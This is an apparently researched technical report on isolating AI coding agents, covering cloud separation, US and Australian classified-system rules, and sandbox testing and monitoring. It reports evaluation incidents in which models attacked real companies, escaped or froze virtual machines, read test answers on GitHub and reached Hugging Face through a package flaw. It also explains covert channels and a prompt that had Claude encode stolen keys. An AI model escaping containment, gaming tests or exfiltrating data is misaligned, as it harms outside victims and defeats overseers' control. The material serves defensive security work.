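A bare-metal instance is a whole physical server without the provider's usual virtual machines on it. It suits the coding service's plan to run microVMs directly on physical servers, but the service's own customers would still share each server with one another.

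**Physical or logical separation.** Physical separation gives each customer different hardware. Logical separation is cheaper and uses software and processor features to keep customers apart on the same server. The best evidence for logical separation is that AWS's hypervisor, designed to keep customers' memory out of reach, protected that memory against L1TF Reloaded, an attack nobody had demonstrated when the hypervisor was designed.

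The evidence for physical separation is Google's result and AMD's mistake about Turin. In both cases, experts believed existing protections were sufficient. Logical separation is only as good as its designers' understanding of the processor. A dedicated server would have prevented strangers from exploiting these flaws even before anyone knew about them.

Physical separation does not protect against network attacks or malicious packages that the customer installs. It is therefore most useful for secrets that stay valuable for years, such as a company's main signing keys. The coding service's ordinary runs contain no lasting credentials and end within 10 minutes, so logical separation with a core for each run is reasonable. Customers with especially sensitive code could pay for their own server.

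Customers can't tell from a FedRAMP level whether they will have a server to themselves, because none of the main separation controls in NIST's baselines requires dedicated hardware. FedRAMP's additions to those baselines may require it, so customers should check what the provider promises for the particular service they want.

A defence customer also has to use a service with the impact level its contract requires, no matter how good another service's isolation is. If the contract also requires physical separation from other customers, the customer cannot use the first two choices in the table.

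### What the provider leaves to the customer

Cloud providers call the division of work between them and their customers "shared responsibility". The Turin flaws are an example. Before Google published its warning, it had already blocked leaks between virtual machines, and between a virtual machine and its host. But one program might still learn the data of another in the same virtual machine, and Google couldn't fix that alone.

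Customers first had to install a patch from their operating system's supplier. They then had to wait for Google to update the processor information that the virtual machine receives. After that, they had to stop and start the machine, because an ordinary restart wasn't enough. Google didn't explain how to tell when the update had arrived. On 12 November, the Linux distribution Debian had a fix for the newest flaw only in its development version, so many Debian users had no official patch to install.

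If the coding service gave each run a separate cloud instance, Google's fix would already have kept the runs apart. Bare-metal servers give the company running the service the most control over its microVMs, but also the most urgent maintenance work, because it would have had to patch its own hypervisor. Until a patch arrived, it could have moved runs to unaffected processors or used each server for only one customer at a time.

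Buying a more complete service reduces that work. Google told users of Cloud Run, which runs containers for them, that they didn't need to do anything about Turin. The coding service could also buy ready-made sandboxes, such as E2B or Vercel Sandbox, which Prasakis names as commercial platforms that run agents in Firecracker microVMs. The company would then have to trust another supplier with its customers' code, and if that code included CUI, the supplier would need the right authorisation too.

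A cloud provider can offer firewalls, but the customer decides what an agent may contact and writes the rules. The agents in AISI's July incident reached outsiders through internet access that AISI had allowed. A FedRAMP authorisation for the provider wouldn't have changed that, because it covers the provider's controls and not the customer's network rules.

Renting also adds a way to get credentials that an owned server may not have. EC2 instances can get temporary credentials from an internal address called the Instance Metadata Service, so programmers don't have to write long-lived keys into their code. But untrusted code on the instance may be able to get the same credentials.

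AWS advises customers to use the service's second version and switch off the first. The coding service should also block its microVMs from reaching the address, as Tracekit Box does, and give the instance only the permissions it needs. The company can test the block by requesting the credentials from inside a microVM and checking that the request fails.

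## What classified systems add

The US government has to authorise a classified system before anyone can run code on it, whereas a cloud customer can rent a server and run code within minutes. The rules for classified systems mainly keep strangers, outside networks and unapproved software away from the data. They require much less confinement of code that is already on the system.

### Getting permission to operate

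Suppose the aircraft-parts maker wins a contract that involves secret engine-test results, and it wants an agent to write and run scripts that chart them. CMMC covers only unclassified systems. For this one, the company has to follow the government's industrial security rule, 32 CFR part 117. The text on eCFR sets out seven steps:

1. Prepare: the company works out what it has to protect and who will do it.
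2. Categorise: it rates the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do.
3. Select: it takes the controls that match those ratings and tailors them.
4. Implement: it puts the controls in place and documents them.
5. Assess: it checks that they work and certifies this to the government.
6. Authorise: a government agency decides whether to accept the system. The company may not process classified information on it before then.
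7. Monitor: the company keeps checking the controls and reports to the agency.

For most defence contractors, the agency is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The contractors it oversees follow its own guide to these steps, according to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*.

Under the CNSS instruction, each owner of information rates the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, and the system takes the highest rating for each of the three. CNSS forbids changing a rating just because managers want lighter or heavier controls. Unless the contract sets other levels, a contractor's system starts at moderate for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability. The contractor then adds any overlays that apply, including the one for classified data.

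Review continues after approval. The contractor must inspect its own classified systems at least every 12 months. CNSS requires a new authorisation at least every three years, unless continuous monitoring replaces it. A serious breach or a significant change to the system also triggers a new authorisation decision.

Nobody could authorise thousands of short-lived sandboxes one at a time, so the parts maker would have to seek approval for the platform and the standard image from which each sandbox starts. An agent may need new packages every week, so the parts maker would then need to agree with DCSA which changes to that image count as significant.

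### Rooms, people and networks

The strictest physical rules protect sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that only specially approved people may see. They may use it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). *ICD 705 SCIFs*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires the government to accredit each SCIF before anyone processes, stores or discusses SCI there. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) lists the dangers inspectors consider, including theft, unauthorised disclosure and electronic interception.

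The parts maker's test results are secret but not SCI, so the company could keep them in an approved "open storage" area instead of a SCIF. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve these areas themselves by following DCSA's procedures, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), the record of a March meeting between government and industry.

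**Emanations.** Computers give off faint radio signals and disturb their power supply, and someone nearby may be able to recover data from either. The government calls its protection against this TEMPEST. It typically involves metal shielding and power-line filters, and the SL5 draft includes both for AI data centres. These measures also matter for untrusted code, because a malicious program could vary the processor's load to send a message to a radio receiver outside the building. That would be a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

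The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes the 2025 update to the SCIF standards as the largest since 2010, with major changes to counter radio and electromagnetic threats. Contractors then planned construction around a 2028 timeline. A memo of 4 May 2026 removed the planning mechanism behind that timeline, according to the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, and version 1.5.1 of the specifications still applies.

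Users of classified systems need a security clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a reason to see the particular information. They must also accept monitoring of what they do on the network. These requirements don't apply to the author of a public package, even though the package's code will run with a cleared user's permissions.

**Networks.** An air gap usually surrounds a whole network rather than a single computer. The Defense Department's secret network, SIPRNet, connects many sites but is separate from the public internet. People using an air-gapped network are not always in a guarded room. ISOO's minutes record an industry representative's concern that contractors working in government offices increasingly use approved portable kits to reach SIPRNet from home. The representative asked for permission to use the kits in accredited company buildings instead, where the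 employer could supervise them.

### One package in

The charting script needs its public package, but a computer on the secret network can't download it. The parts maker could bring it in as follows:

1. An employee downloads the package, and every package it depends on, to an unclassified computer. The employee records a checksum for each file.
2. Security staff check where the files came from and scan them for malicious code.
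3. The company approves the package and adds it to the allowlist of software.
4. A data transfer agent, a person with permission to move files between networks, copies the files onto a disc or sends them through a cross-domain solution.
5. Staff on the secret network compare the checksums, test the package and put it in a read-only store, from which the agent's sandboxes can install it.

If the employee forgets one dependency, the company has to repeat most of the process.

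Approval is harder to get under CNSS's rules than under NIST's baselines. CNSS includes CM-7(8), the strictest rule on compiled code without a warranty or source code, at every integrity rating, while NIST leaves it out of all three of its baselines. On a strict reading, even an ordinary Python package needs the authorising official's approval if it contains compiled parts.

Moving files between networks has its own restrictions. DCSA's *RMF FAQ* (2018) counts data transfer agents as privileged users, even when they only move files from a less sensitive network to a more sensitive one. Removable media can carry data in both directions, so companies usually treat a USB stick as classified once someone plugs it into a classified computer. A write-once disc partly avoids this problem. CNSS also cites its policy on removable media as a reason for software allowlists, since an allowlist can stop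 a program on a USB stick from running.

A cross-domain solution sits between the two networks. It checks each file from one side against a set of rules and releases it to the other side only if it passes. NIST's catalogue describes several possible checks under AC-4. The device can confirm that a file's contents match its stated type, reject unapproved formats, or hold the file for a person to review. It can also enforce one-way traffic in hardware, for example with an optical cable that has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. CNSS leaves the detailed requirements for these devices to a separate overlay.

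These checks work best on simple data with a rigid format, such as a list of coordinates, where the device can reject anything unexpected. A software package is much harder to check because it is supposed to contain instructions. A filter can confirm that a file is valid Python, but it can't generally determine what the program will do. The package's safety therefore depends on the people who approved it, and few companies could read every line of a large package and its dependencies.

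The model sees the files the agent works on, so it also has to run on the secret network or on a cloud service approved for secret data.

### One result out

Suppose the agent produces a chart of the engine tests, and an engineer wants to send the general trend, which is not secret, to an unclassified supplier. The chart comes from a secret system, so the company should treat it as secret until someone reviews it against the contract's classification guidance.

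An image is a poor choice for this transfer because a malicious package could hide test data in colour changes too small for a reviewer to see. A short table of numbers is easier to check, but it can also carry hidden data. Two unneeded decimal places on each of 100 numbers could hold about 660 bits, enough for two 256-bit encryption keys. The company should round the numbers with its own trusted program and set the cross-domain solution to accept only a fixed number of rows and digits. A data transfer agent then releases the table and records the transfer.

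Rounding can't remove information from the digits that remain. A package could still falsify the trend to send a few bits through the approved result, which is what Lampson called a legitimate channel. The air gap stops a program from sending data without approval, but any approved result can still carry some hidden information.

If secret data gets through, the government calls it a data spill. The industrial security rule requires contractors to plan how they will contain one. DCSA told the March meeting that the government owner of the data decides whether the company may clean the affected drives or must destroy them. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reports that DCSA documented 815 security violations by contractors in fiscal year 2025. That figure includes other kinds of violation besides spills.

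### How far the rules trust software isolation

*Guidelines for system hardening* (2026), a chapter of the Australian Signals Directorate's Information Security Manual, covers the use of software to separate several SECRET or TOP SECRET environments on one physical server. Control ISM-1461 requires the server and everything on it to have the same classification and belong to the same security domain, meaning a group of systems under one security policy.

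The rule exists because someone who controls one environment, whether by breaking in or by renting it, might exploit a flaw or a wrong setting in the isolation software to reach the others. It covers hypervisors, containers and application sandboxes, however good they are. A TOP SECRET virtual machine therefore could not share a server with a SECRET one even under AWS's hypervisor, despite AWS's mathematical proof of it.

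The Australian Signals Directorate accepts more sharing below SECRET. An organisation may put environments of different sensitivity on one server if it meets several conditions, which also apply at the higher levels:

- The supplier of the isolation software has shown a commitment to secure design, preferably including programming languages that prevent memory errors.
- The organisation removes functions it doesn't need, restricts access to the management interface and hardens the underlying operating system.
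- It applies patches promptly and replaces software that the supplier no longer supports.
- It monitors the isolation software and the operating system for changes and collects their logs centrally.

ISM-1461, the rule for SECRET and TOP SECRET environments, allows two SECRET environments in the same domain to share a server, separated by containers. The parts maker could therefore run an agent's scripts in a container next to a database of secret designs and still comply. The rule protects one classification or domain from another, but it does not protect a project from untrusted code in the same domain.

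The US baselines contain no equivalent sentence. No CNSS baseline includes SC-49 or SC-50, the catalogue's controls on hardware-enforced and software-enforced separation. The CNSS overlays may contain more, but some are on a restricted website.

Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's cloud grade for secret data, comes closest to the Australian rule. The department's cloud requirements have traditionally let government customers at this level share hardware, with logical separation between them, but kept other customers on separate hardware. As in Australia, software may separate customers within the trusted group, but is not enough to separate the group from the public. Thiergart and colleagues name FedRAMP's high baseline and the CNSS instruction as the reference frameworks for Impact Level 6.

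The table compares a typical commercial cloud with a US or Australian classified system.

| Practice | Commercial cloud | Classified system |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' virtual machines share a server | Normal | Australia forbids it at SECRET and TOP SECRET unless classification and domain match |
| A server connects directly to the internet | The customer decides | CNSS's baselines forbid it for every national security system |
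| A user installs a compiled public package | The customer decides | CNSS requires the authorising official's approval if the package lacks a warranty or source code |
| Data sits in a foreign data centre | The customer often chooses the country | CNSS's baselines require US jurisdiction |
| Work starts before any official approves the system | Normal | The US industrial security rule forbids it |

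### Untrusted code already inside

If the charting package turns out to be malicious, it can't contact its author, download a second program or attack outside computers from the secret network, so the harm has a clear limit. A real air gap would have stopped the agents in OpenAI's July incident from reaching Hugging Face, because they needed a route to the internet to do so.

The package would still run beside valuable data. Without sending any data out, it could alter the test results, delete files or look for other computers on the same network. The contractor's default rating gives little protection against this kind of harm because it sets integrity and availability to low. At low integrity, CNSS's baselines don't require digital signatures on new software (CM-14) or tools that detect unauthorised changes to it (SI-7). The overlay for classified data may add such controls, and a careful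 builder would ask for a higher integrity rating where false results could cause an engine to fail.

The air gap also delays security updates. CNSS gives organisations 30 days to install them, and staff have to carry each one in and test it. Some updates need an internet connection to confirm that they are genuine. In March, industry representatives asked the government for guidance on this problem in the firmware of communications security equipment. Until an update is installed, code on the network can exploit a flaw that has already been fixed elsewhere.

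Defenders of these rules can reply that malicious code should rarely get in and should not get far. CNSS requires an allowlist of software at every confidentiality and integrity rating, whereas NIST requires one only at moderate and above. From moderate confidentiality upwards, CNSS also requires separate subnetworks for chosen critical functions. An intruder who takes over the charting server would then face another barrier before reaching the design database.

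This works well for ordinary software that rarely changes, but less well for agents, because nobody can list their new scripts in advance. Separate subnetworks limit how far bad code can spread, but they don't protect whatever a script needs for its task.

CNSS's rules on mobile code, which sort it into categories by risk, come closer to requiring a sandbox. Category 2 covers code with limited, controlled access to a computer's files and services. CNSS allows this code with suitable protection, such as a constrained environment with no access to files and no network access except to the address the code came from. But the code may run outside that environment if it comes from a trusted source over an assured channel, such as SIPRNet or an ordinary encrypted connection.

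A model's script might therefore run unconfined if the company declares the model a trusted source. That would be a mistake, because a planted instruction can change what a trusted model writes. The same rules block new kinds of mobile code until an official has assessed their risk, which gives a cautious organisation a reason to stop agents altogether.

Otherwise, CNSS adds few confinement requirements. Like NIST's baselines, its baselines omit the controls on confined environments and detonation chambers. The coding service planned to add seven controls that NIST's baselines leave out, and CNSS includes only two of them, SC-7(10) on preventing data theft and SC-5(1) on attacks against other systems. Limiting resources and running time, destroying each sandbox after use and analysing covert channels remain optional unless an overlay requires them.

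The parts maker should therefore build the same sandbox inside the air gap that it would build outside. Each run should get a new microVM on its own subnetwork, with a read-only copy of just the test results it needs. The agent should be unable to write to the package store or the original results. These measures cost little compared with the rest of a classified system, and they address the harm that the air gap does not prevent.

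### Time and money

DCSA told the March meeting that it took an average of 64 days to assess and authorise a contractor's system, within its limit of 90. That average does not include the time needed to build the system or the room that houses it. DCSA had authorised 548 systems so far in fiscal year 2026, and about 4,550 were active.

Accrediting a facility takes longer, at 12 to 18 months according to industry representatives at the same meeting. If a company could start on its system only after that, the 64-day average for systems would bring the total to roughly 14 to 20 months. The representatives also warned that a new government tool for assessing emanation risks tended to rate every case as high, which would force companies to pay for shielding they might not need.

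Under ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), all intelligence agencies are supposed to be able to use a SCIF that meets the common standards. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), based on evidence from 105 organisations, found that SCIF accreditation was "uneven and unpredictable", and that companies build redundant facilities because agencies don't reliably accept or share one another's. MITRE attributed the problem more to how officials apply the rules than to the rules themselves. It also recommended reusing standard designs for cross-domain solutions, which should spare each project from designing its own.

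There appears to be no official public figure for the cost per square foot of a SCIF, or for the cost of buying and running a cross-domain solution. A builder would need quotes for both, and a separate budget for the staff who review transfers.

Delays in approving people also cost money. A Department of the Air Force pilot programme cut the time it took to give contractors access to SCI by 60–80%. A defence official told the March meeting that this recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work.

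Small companies may soon be able to share the largest expenses. A pilot programme under the 2025 defence authorisation act lets small contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a commercial provider's approved systems instead of building their own. DCSA has announced a version that stores no data at the customer's site. The parts maker could then rent the room and the network, but it would again have to ask who else runs code on the provider's servers.

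## Testing the sandbox before and during use

A running sandbox can be set up differently from what its documents describe. This happened in 2026 at Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities for developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Models attacked real organisations from test machines that were supposed to be offline.

### An open connection nobody had tested

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into simulated systems. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online. One made-up company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In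 another exercise, a model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one.

The break-ins happened in six runs, the earliest in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 trial runs would have shown no incidents about 90% of the time. But the internet connection was there all along, so a single attempt to load an outside web page would have revealed it.

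No isolation boundary failed in these cases. OpenAI (2026) says its models, which also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment, needed no sophisticated escape or unknown flaw to get online. A stronger virtual machine with the same network settings would have made no difference.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating the summer's incidents as one repeated failure. The table shows which of them a connection test could have prevented.

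| Incident | What went wrong | Would a connection test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models in Irregular's environment | A mistaken setting left the internet open | Yes |
| Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, tested by Frontier Security | An allowlist meant for package maintenance also permitted GitHub, where the model found the test's answers | Yes, if the tester had listed GitHub as forbidden |
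| AISI's hacking exercises | AISI allowed internet access without telling the agents how they could use it | No, because AISI intended the connection |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | The agents exploited an unknown flaw in a permitted package service | No, because direct access was blocked |

A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Anthropic now requires outside testers who work with reduced safeguards to keep models offline by default, check the systems before testing and monitor throughout, according to Dey's August Reuters report, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*.

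### Checks before each run

The coding service should first inspect its configuration, which takes little effort and catches obvious mistakes. The inspection needs to cover the rules the system will actually apply, because these can differ from what an engineer wrote.

*Sandbox Network Isolation*, the manual for a system that the evaluation organisation METR uses to run AI agents, describes several ways a sandbox can be less isolated than it appears. One program's network setting can open the internet to nearly every other program in the same sandbox. A program that doesn't specify an isolation method may run in an ordinary container, even if the engineer assumed it would run in gVisor. When a proxy controls the traffic, the usual list of permitted sites is empty because the real list is stored elsewhere, so someone who checked only the usual list would wrongly conclude that the sandbox could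 contact nothing.

METR tells users to check the final rules before any run where isolation matters, but its system doesn't yet test them automatically. The coding service starts 10,000 runs a day, so it has to automate the inspection and the connection test.

For the connection test, a small program inside each new microVM tries everything the run must not be able to do:

- contact an outside server that the company controls, by name and by numerical address
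- look up a name that isn't on the allowlist
- contact another run, the host's management software or the address that gives out cloud credentials
- upload a file to the package cache

Every attempt must fail. The program also downloads one permitted package, which must succeed, because otherwise a broken test program would appear to pass.

The test has to check for a real reply from the destination. In some of METR's sandboxes, a proxy accepts a connection before it has reached the destination, so every destination appears to be open. An open destination can also appear blocked if the test times out before a slow reply arrives. The company can avoid both mistakes by checking its outside server's records for any sign of contact.

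The test must finish before any untrusted package loads, because a malicious package could fake the result. If the company later cuts the network before copying in the customer's code, the host should confirm that the new rule is in force. If the test's connection attempts run in parallel and each waits up to two seconds for a reply, they add about 0.3% to the length of a 10-minute run.

A sandbox needs testing during use as well as at launch, because its settings and the internet both change. Irregular had checked its made-up company name for clashes with real companies but missed a little-known website. It now recommends checking again before each run, partly because people register new names all the time.

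If any forbidden attempt succeeds, the company should end the run, stop sending work to that host and alert an engineer.

### Checks during and after a run

Next, the company plants marked credentials (canaries), which are fake keys that open nothing but raise an alarm when anyone tries to use them. The company can put one in each microVM and others where no run should be able to read them, such as on the host and in a dummy customer's project. If someone uses a key planted in a microVM, data has left the sandbox, and if that key was planted on the host, a run may also have crossed the isolation boundary.

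Searching outgoing traffic for a key's text is less reliable, because code can disguise the text first. In Anthropic's February exercise, the malicious prompt told Claude to encode the cloud keys before sending them. Marked text can still show where information has spread. When Anthropic staff discussed that prompt on internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat, so staff added a marked phrase to show whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

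The company should next test the resource limits with programs that deliberately try to exceed them. These programs can disturb other customers, so the company should run them on a spare host whenever it changes the host software or the standard image.

The tester should also monitor the host from another machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model couldn't break out of Firecracker but froze the whole host. A freeze on one of the coding service's hosts would end as many as 30 customers' runs at once.

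After each run, the company checks that the sandbox's microVM has stopped and its virtual disk is gone. It also tries any token it issued to make sure the token no longer works. It regularly runs marker tests to check that nothing carries over to the next run.

Staff should also practise stopping runs early. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published on 12 November 2026, recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September when the company needed it.

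### Adversarial testing and what it has found

Routine checks find only the problems that somebody anticipated. Once the sandbox passes them, the company should pay specialists to try to break out of it, or have a capable model try, as OpenAI does continuously. The company should repeat the attempt after major changes.

The results of testing sandboxes against capable models have changed quickly. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 test scenarios, all with deliberate weaknesses, built at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In March 2026 no model could solve the hardest of them, but within about two months Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the public version. In August, Trail of Bits reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had escaped three times from an off-the-shelf virtual machine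 on a developer's computer.

Neither result gives a failure rate for the coding service. The containers were deliberately weak, and the model attacking the virtual machine worked for about 12 hours at a time, whereas the service's runs last 10 minutes. The model's failure against Firecracker supports the choice of a microVM, although Trail of Bits thinks the model might have succeeded with more time.

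An adversarial test of a sandbox needs a second sandbox around it. Marchand and colleagues put each test container inside a virtual machine, so that a model that escaped the container would still be confined. During development, they still found four unintended ways to reach the target. The coding service should therefore check the outer layer as carefully as the sandbox under test, and keep that layer off the internet.

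The testers also need written limits on what they may attack. AISI thinks unclear instructions may have contributed to its July incident. But the Australian guidance warns against relying on instructions alone, since a model may ignore or misunderstand them.

### What 1,000 clean tests can show

Suppose the company runs 1,000 independent tests of a guarantee and sees no failures. If each test had a probability p of failing, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be (1 − p)^1,000. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

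If a sandbox passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 runs a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 failures a day.

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests. The company would need about 30,000 clean tests, or three days' worth of runs, to lower it to one failure a day, and about 11 million, or three years' worth, to lower it to one failure a year.

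Running the same script on the same image repeatedly doesn't produce independent tests. If the script never tries a particular kind of connection, a thousand passing runs provide no evidence that the sandbox blocks it.

Even the 0.3% bound is unreliable against an adaptive adversary, who learns from each attempt and changes tactics, because the calculation assumes that future runs will fail at the same rate as the tests. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it in every later run. Each time Trail of Bits updated or rebuilt the software around its virtual machine, the model found different flaws. A tester who only repeated the previous attack after each update could have recorded a pass despite the new flaws.

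Test results also depend on the attacker's computing budget. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of that budget, so each doubling added about the same amount. Many of their attempts cost only about $1. A thousand failed attempts on a small budget therefore don't rule out success on a larger one.

The statistical bound is still useful for accidents and for malicious packages whose authors can't see or respond to the tests. Against adaptive attackers, the company should rely more on measures that limit the damage after an escape, such as keeping long-lived credentials off the hosts and blocking the hosts' own internet access.

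### How each set of rules gathers evidence

NIST's assessment guide, Special Publication 800-53A, gives assessors three methods. They can examine documents, settings and records; interview the people responsible; or test a control by using it and comparing the result with the expected one. To check the coding service's network rule, an assessor could read the firewall settings, ask an engineer which people are allowed to change them, and try to reach an outside website from a sandbox.

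Assessors don't have to use every method on every control. Their choice of methods matters because in Irregular's case an interview would probably have produced the same mistaken answer that Anthropic had put in its instructions.

CMMC assessors use the same three methods, as do contractors assessing themselves during the suspension. A Level 2 result normally lasts three years, so if a contractor opened its sandboxes to the internet by mistake soon after passing, an outside assessor might not notice until the next assessment.

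FedRAMP's "continuous monitoring" has traditionally required cloud providers to scan for known flaws at least monthly and have an outside assessment every year. For classified systems, the authorising official mostly reviews evidence that other people have collected, so the official's knowledge is only as recent as the last report from those people.

The table shows how each would deal with a flaw in the host's kernel that became public yesterday.

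| Source of evidence | Usual timing | Would it reveal yesterday's flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 assessment | Every three years | Only if an assessment happened to be under way |
| FedRAMP monitoring | Scans at least monthly, outside assessment yearly | At the next scan, or sooner if the provider follows security alerts |
| Authorising official's review | Before use, then every three years or through continuous monitoring | Only if the people monitoring the system report it |
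| An AI developer's continuous attacks on its own sandbox | Constantly | Possibly, even before the flaw became public |

Cloud monitoring is therefore the most likely of the three government schemes to reveal the flaw. But contractors aren't free to wait three years, because the 110 requirements behind CMMC Level 2 include following security alerts and scanning when new flaws become known. A contractor that meets these requirements could find the flaw within a day, although no assessor would be there to confirm it.

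Many scanners compare installed software with a list of published flaws, and could have missed one that Trail of Bits' model used. The kernel's developers had already fixed that flaw, but nobody had recognised it as a security problem, so the fix hadn't reached the tester's version of Linux. Trail of Bits now considers a system with rapid updates a requirement for running capable agents.

The coding service should check its hosts against new alerts every day. When it needs to update a host, it can stop sending new runs there and wait 10 minutes for the current ones to finish.

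### Seeing inside a virtual machine

Endpoint monitoring software on staff computers can't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, because the whole machine appears as a single process. Containers are easier to monitor because their processes run on the host's kernel.

Exporting logs after an agent has acted, as Claude Cowork does, helps an investigation but can't stop an attack. Anthropic points out that if planted instructions lead an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

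The coding service can combine several remedies:

- **A recorder inside the guest** can report each new process and file change as it happens. The host should end any run whose recorder goes silent, in case code in the guest has switched it off. False reports would be harder to detect.
- **The agent program**, which runs outside the microVM, can record each command before sending it in and inspect each result before the model reads it. It can't see what a package does in the background.
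- **A network proxy on the host** can record every connection. METR keeps such a log outside its sandboxes but warns that it can lose records. For some connections, the proxy doesn't read the traffic and records only the destination and the amount of data.
- **A snapshot of a suspicious microVM**, including its memory and disk, lets specialists examine it later. It would also help a defence contractor meet its duty to preserve evidence.

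Live monitoring is more useful if it can act without waiting for a person. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the July exercises began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The coding service would complete 30,000 runs in three days. AISI has since added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, and resumed most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

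Anthropic now uses a model to watch for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the model detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Such a monitor can miss things, so it can't replace the network block.

The coding service's traffic should be easier to monitor than Irregular's. In a hacking exercise, legitimate actions look like attacks and constantly set off alarms. An ordinary coding run needs to contact only the package cache, so an attempt to reach anything else is unusual enough to justify ending the run.

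The company should also keep a short record of how it set up each run. A commentary in SC Media, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, asks whether a testing company that discovers a faulty setting three months later could tell which customers' tests it had affected. The coding service could answer that question about its own runs if it stored the image version, host, kernel version, network rules and pre-run test results for each one. These records don't contain the customer's code, so the company can keep them long after it has destroyed the microVM.

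## Comparing strictness and cost for one workload

The coding service now has a design for its sandbox and a way to test it, but some customers will ask for something that sounds stricter, such as a government data centre or a server of their own. The same workload could run in any of five arrangements:

- Shared-host microVM: each run gets a new microVM on a server that several customers share. This is the coding service's own plan.
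- Dedicated cloud host: one customer's runs have a rented server to themselves.
- Government cloud region: the service rents machines that a cloud provider sells for government work, and holds its own FedRAMP authorisation at the moderate baseline.
- Contractor enclave: the aircraft-parts maker runs the agent on a separate part of its network that holds CUI and meets CMMC Level 2.
- Classified network: the parts maker runs the agent on an authorised secret system with the default security ratings.

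### The guarantees side by side

The microVM column covers only the isolation boundary, not the network rules and file checks the service plans to add. The other columns show what each arrangement supplies before anyone adds a sandbox. "Required by rule" means a binding rule requires at least part of the guarantee, and "provided in practice" means the guarantee comes with the product. "Left to the operator" means the rules or the supplier allow for the protection but don't require it. "Absent" means neither covers it.

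| Guarantee | Shared-host microVM | Dedicated cloud host | Government cloud region | Contractor enclave with CUI | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run can alter the host | Provided in practice | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | Left to the operator |
| No run can read another customer's data | Provided in practice | Provided in practice | Required by rule | Left to the operator | Left to the operator |
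| Only downloads from the registry | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | Required by rule | Required by rule | Required by rule |
| No lasting credential inside | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | Left to the operator |
| Fixed limits on processors, memory, disk and time | Provided in practice | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | Absent | Left to the operator |
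| Nothing reaches a later run | Provided in practice | Left to the operator | Required by rule | Required by rule | Required by rule |
| Returned files cannot run or point elsewhere | Absent | Absent | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | Required by rule |
| A record the run cannot change | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | Required by rule | Required by rule | Required by rule |

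**Altering the host.** An operator could comply with the rules of any of the last four arrangements while running an agent's scripts without a sandbox. The government labels mostly set requirements for support staff and data location. Google Cloud's *Data Boundary via Assured Workloads* lists what each label adds. For FedRAMP High, support staff must pass background checks and work in the United States, and data must stay there. The descriptions of Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5 are identical apart from the number, and cover only vetted US support staff and US data locations.

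These workloads run on Google's public cloud infrastructure with extra controls, according to Google Cloud's *Assured Workloads Quick Start Guide*. Google Cloud also mentions "sophisticated isolation" in announcing its government authorisations, but this protects customers' data from unauthorised access and doesn't separate a customer's machine from the code the customer runs on it.

**Reading another customer's data.** The cell for a dedicated server is correct only if the coding service also assigns each of its customers a different server. AWS promises in *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* to keep hardware separate from other AWS accounts, but the service would normally run all its customers inside one account. Google Cloud offers labels that keep chosen workloads on different servers, which would provide the needed separation.

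The contractor enclave and the classified network have no outside customers, so their cells refer to the company's other projects. A script can usually read those projects if the engineer who started it can.

**Leftovers from earlier runs.** In this row, "required by rule" means weaker protection than "provided in practice". The government rules cover leftover data but not a malicious program that stays dormant until the next run, while a new microVM removes both.

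**Resource limits.** A runaway test could stop every other job in the enclave without breaking any of the 110 requirements.

The classified network has the strictest rule for returned files, but it covers only files that leave the network, not those sent to an engineer on the same network. The reviewer also looks mainly for secrets rather than for a script that will run on the recipient's computer.

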